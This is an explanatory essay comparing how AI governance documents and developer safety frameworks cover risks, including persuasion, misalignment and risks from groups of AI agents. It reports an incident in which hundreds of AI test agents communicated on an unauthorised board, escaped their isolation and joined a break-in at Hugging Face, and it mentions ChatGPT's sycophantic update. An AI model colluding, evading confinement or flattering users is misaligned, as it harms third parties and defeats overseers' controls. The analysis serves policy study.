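Toxic content and environmental harm have the same number of mentions, but a document that mentions toxic content is about eight times as likely to contain detailed measures. Coverage also depends on how risks are grouped. Governance failure belongs to the same domain as environmental harm and the devaluation of work, so at least 39% of the documents cover something in that domain. Counting by domain would make it look as if the federal government had given socioeconomic and environmental harm plenty of attention.

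The counts include proposals as well as laws in force, and give a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. Most of the archive comes from the United States, largely from the federal government, so the map can't show how the world regulates AI.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the classifier tends to score documents too highly when they contain governance language, so the high ranking of governance failure is doubtful. Under the scoring rules, a bill that sets up an oversight board should count as covering governance failure only if it describes how oversight might fail. That distinction is hard for a classifier to apply hundreds of times. A note on an older version of the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned readers not to rely on that ranking at all.

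Classification errors can also easily distort the counts for rare risks. If the classifier wrongly recorded multi-agent risks in 1% of the 684 documents, it would produce about seven false mentions, and Hung and colleagues found only nine. Seven errors would make almost no difference to the 332 mentions of security. The six-document comparison could hardly have shown whether the nine were correct, because six documents chosen at random would have only about an 8% chance of including any of them. A fuller validation study is under way.

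The appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper mistakenly swaps the descriptions of two categories, one for fraud and targeted manipulation and the other for cyberattacks and weapons. It is therefore unclear whether 160 or 112 documents mention fraud and manipulation.

### Twenty-one prominent instruments

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) covers only 21 well-known instruments, including the EU's AI Act, international declarations and companies' safety policies, but scores each on 29 risks. An instrument gets 0 if it doesn't mention a risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it includes specific requirements or recommendations, and 3 if something such as audits or penalties backs these up. The average score was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the scores were 0 and only 2% were 3.

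This average is less alarming than it sounds. If a country had 29 laws, each perfectly enforced and dealing with a different one of the 29 risks, every law would score 3 on its own risk and 0 on the other 28. The average would be 0.10 even though every risk was covered. The highest score that any instrument gets on each risk would be more useful. Franklin gives part of this information by reporting that 11 of the 29 risks score close to zero in all 21 instruments. The poorly covered areas include monitoring for models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and coordination between countries in an AI emergency.

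Both Franklin and the MIT group found little coverage of economic harm, but their results differ on alignment. "Alignment & Control" was Franklin's highest-scoring category, at 1.04, while only 38 of the 684 federal documents mention AI pursuing its own goals. The most likely reason is that they chose different documents. Franklin looked for instruments relevant to the most advanced AI and included the policies of the companies that build it, whereas many federal documents concern how agencies should use ordinary software.

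Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and 0.3 on economic risks, and DeepMind's framework scored 2.3 and 0.0. The EU's AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment. Franklin argues that companies cover the risks they must control to keep selling AI and leave out risks they contribute to, such as job losses and market concentration. Those incentives don't explain why federal agencies and members of Congress, who don't sell AI, also wrote little about the devaluation of work. Franklin's other explanation, that institutions write about risks they already have the tools to handle, covers both groups. A laboratory can run a safety test, for example, but no single body can deal with mass unemployment.

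### Agents acting together

A taxonomy used in this way is a set of questions about whether a document covers each category, and nobody is asked about a risk that has no category. The 2024 repository had no category for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding, coming into conflict or setting off a chain of failures. If a framework had warned in 2024 that AI agents might collude, the researchers would have had to file the warning under another category, such as security or misaligned goals, and the gap would not have shown up in their results. They later added a category for multi-agent risks. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes the addition but criticises the repository for still having no main category for how organisations control the identities and access rights of AI agents.

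Franklin had the same difficulty, since autonomous agents did not fit cleanly into any of his 29 risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares its own categories with those of many other frameworks and finds strong coverage of agents only in frameworks written specifically about them.

An incident in July 2026 showed that the risk was real. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack, according to METR.

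Testing one agent at a time is a poor way to find such behaviour. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting the first message that others can answer. A test of a single agent will almost certainly miss this, but among 1,200 agents the chance that at least one will post is about 70%. A lone agent that posts also gets no reply, so even a tester who notices the message may think it harmless.

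A better list would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI's framework already covered cyberattacks and described the danger of models that get around "sandboxing or monitoring", the controls meant to confine them. It also mentioned models "colluding with oversight models". It did not describe hundreds of agents organising among themselves, but doing so might not have stopped these agents from getting out, since describing the danger of models evading their controls did not. The incident does seem to have affected OpenAI's thinking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, the company cited it as a sign of growing risk, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new framework was on the way.

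### What developers commit to look for

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them. The risks these companies name can therefore shape what regulators later ask about.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked" categories, which the company must measure before each major release, and five "research" categories, which it is still learning how to measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying this version on 1 September 2026, when it judged Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds at which a developer should take stronger precautions. The table compares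 these two frameworks with Google DeepMind's, as revised in September 2025, and the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Named | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | No threshold | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Named | Named |
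| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Named | Source of loss of control |
| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Parts under research | Threshold | Named | Named |
| Manipulation of people | Dropped | No threshold | Named | Named |
| Groups of AI agents | No category | No threshold | No category | Source of risk |

Biological and chemical weapons are the only risks that all four frameworks name outright. Some of the differences between the frameworks are smaller than they look. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but it clearly takes them seriously, since it searched its own test records for break-ins. Its thresholds are also a minimum, as the policy requires regular risk reports in which the company must give its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Readers can then challenge the choice of risks as well as the results, which few of the documents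 discussed so far allow.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. AI must have a plausible way to cause the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

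Someone has to set priorities, and these criteria are at least explicit, but a risk has to meet all five. If half of the serious risks met each criterion, independently of the others, only about 3% would meet them all. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable problems. The research categories partly answer this by including risks that OpenAI thinks could be severe but can't yet measure well. They don't cover risks that nobody at the company has thought of. A harm that builds up slowly may also fail the last criterion, however large it becomes.

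### Persuasion comes off one list and goes onto others

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework and stopped assessing "mass manipulation" before releases. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with persuasion by other means, such as the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts disagreed about the new framework as a whole, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

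Three months later, the EU code made "harmful manipulation" one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a similar category for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said this put into practice its earlier research on how AI systems manipulate people and how to test for it.

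In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left persuasion out because it considered the ability too poorly understood. The current policy has no threshold for persuasion either. Anthropic says the policy focuses on catastrophic risks, and that its usage rules and research on social effects address other concerns. The policy does include manipulation as something a misaligned model might do, but it doesn't cover a political campaign using a model to manipulate people.

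These companies were looking at much the same technology, so their disagreement must come largely from the different questions they asked. If someone used a chatbot to swing a close election, the case would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because nobody would die and no one could put a price on the damage. It would easily qualify if the test were whether a model could distort the beliefs of a large population. OpenAI did not specify which of its criteria persuasion failed to meet, but the definition of severe harm is an obvious candidate.

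OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category and Google DeepMind added it within about five months of each other. Commercial interest does not fully explain the difference, since a persuasion test could delay a product at either company. However, OpenAI depended far more on a chatbot, and Google had reason to expect that European regulators would soon ask about manipulation anyway.

Keeping persuasion as a risk category would probably not have helped OpenAI catch the sycophantic update to ChatGPT, which it began releasing nine days after dropping the category. A persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's minds, but the update's fault was that it agreed with what people already thought. A model that flatters everyone could still score low on a persuasion test.

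### How the EU code looks beyond its own list

The EU code applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also asks developers to look for others.

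A developer starts with five broad types of harm: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. For each, it lists the risks its model could pose. The code gives examples to consider, such as major accidents, damage to mental health and the concentration of power. The developer is also supposed to draw on outside information, including past incidents, published research, forecasts and expert interviews. It then decides which risks on its list are large enough to be systemic, assesses those along with the four named ones, and describes the process in a report to the European Commission's AI Office.

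The code also lists sources of risk. These include a model's abilities and its tendencies, such as a tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. The code, published a year before the Hugging Face incident, does not treat groups of agents as a risk in their own right, but a developer who worked through the list conscientiously would have had to consider them.

This combination of a closed question and an open one is sensible, because people miss things when they get only a list or only a blank page. The five types and the list of sources prompt a search without supplying the answer, a little like the guide words in a HAZOP study. Signatories also agree to include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour, instead of only measuring abilities they already suspect a model has.

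A conscientious developer of the hypothetical medicines chatbot would list "dangerous medical advice" under public health, but might not get more specific. The developer decides whether a risk is systemic, much as New York employers decide whether the hiring law covers their software, and missing warnings in one language might not seem large enough to count. A developer that wanted a short list could also go through every step and find nothing. The AI Office can question the result, but its staff would need to know enough about the model to suspect that something was missing.

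### When low coverage is not neglect

When one of these comparisons shows a blank for a risk, another law often covers it. Fraud, for example, is illegal in the United States whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, but AGORA leaves out most laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that use manipulative techniques to cause significant harm, so a company that leaves persuasion out of its safety framework may still have legal duties about it.

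The problem is clearest in finance. Hung and colleagues compared their counts with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to the same 24 risks. The typical expert rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of them, but in each of the seven domains, fewer than 30% of the documents mentioned it. Health care also had high vulnerability ratings and low coverage. Hung and colleagues note that both industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, mostly under laws that AGORA excludes. But they add that general rules may not cover new problems, such as decisions that nobody can explain.

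Hung and colleagues' measure of the gap also needs careful interpretation, because a sector's gap can grow when documents are published about other sectors. They convert the experts' rating, from 1 to 5, into a score from 0 to 1, and subtract the share of documents on a risk that mention the sector. Suppose experts give finance a 5 for some risk, which becomes a score of 1, and three of the ten documents on that risk mention finance. The gap is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. If Congress then publishes ten more documents about the same risk in schools, and none mention finance, the share falls to three in 20 and the gap grows to 0.85, although the regulation of banks has not changed. The measure can still rank sectors roughly, and Hung and colleagues claim no more than that.

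A low count may also reflect sound priorities. Hotels and restaurants get little attention in the federal documents, but they have been slow to adopt AI, and a government with limited staff could reasonably leave them until later. This defence is weaker for multi-agent risks, because the experts agreed that several sectors were highly vulnerable to them. Still, a sector can be highly vulnerable to a risk that is unlikely to occur. The experts rated the MIT group's 24 categories, so comparing their ratings with the counts can reveal mismatches within that list but not risks missing from it.

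High coverage can also mislead, as it did when British risk assessments cited a SARS plan that may never have existed. None of the voluntary instruments that Franklin examined scored a 3 on any risk, because nothing outside an organisation forces it to follow them. Even a 3 shows only that an instrument provides for enforcement, and New York's hiring law, with its daily fines, might well earn one. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* similarly criticises a tracker of new laws, enforcement actions and compliance costs for measuring the volume of governance but not its quality.

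Coverage counts are therefore most useful for deciding what to read next. For each gap in coverage, someone has to find out whether another law applies, whether anyone enforces that law, and whether the omission was deliberate. This work could start quickly for multi-agent risks, since only nine federal documents mention them and one person could read the relevant passages in a day.
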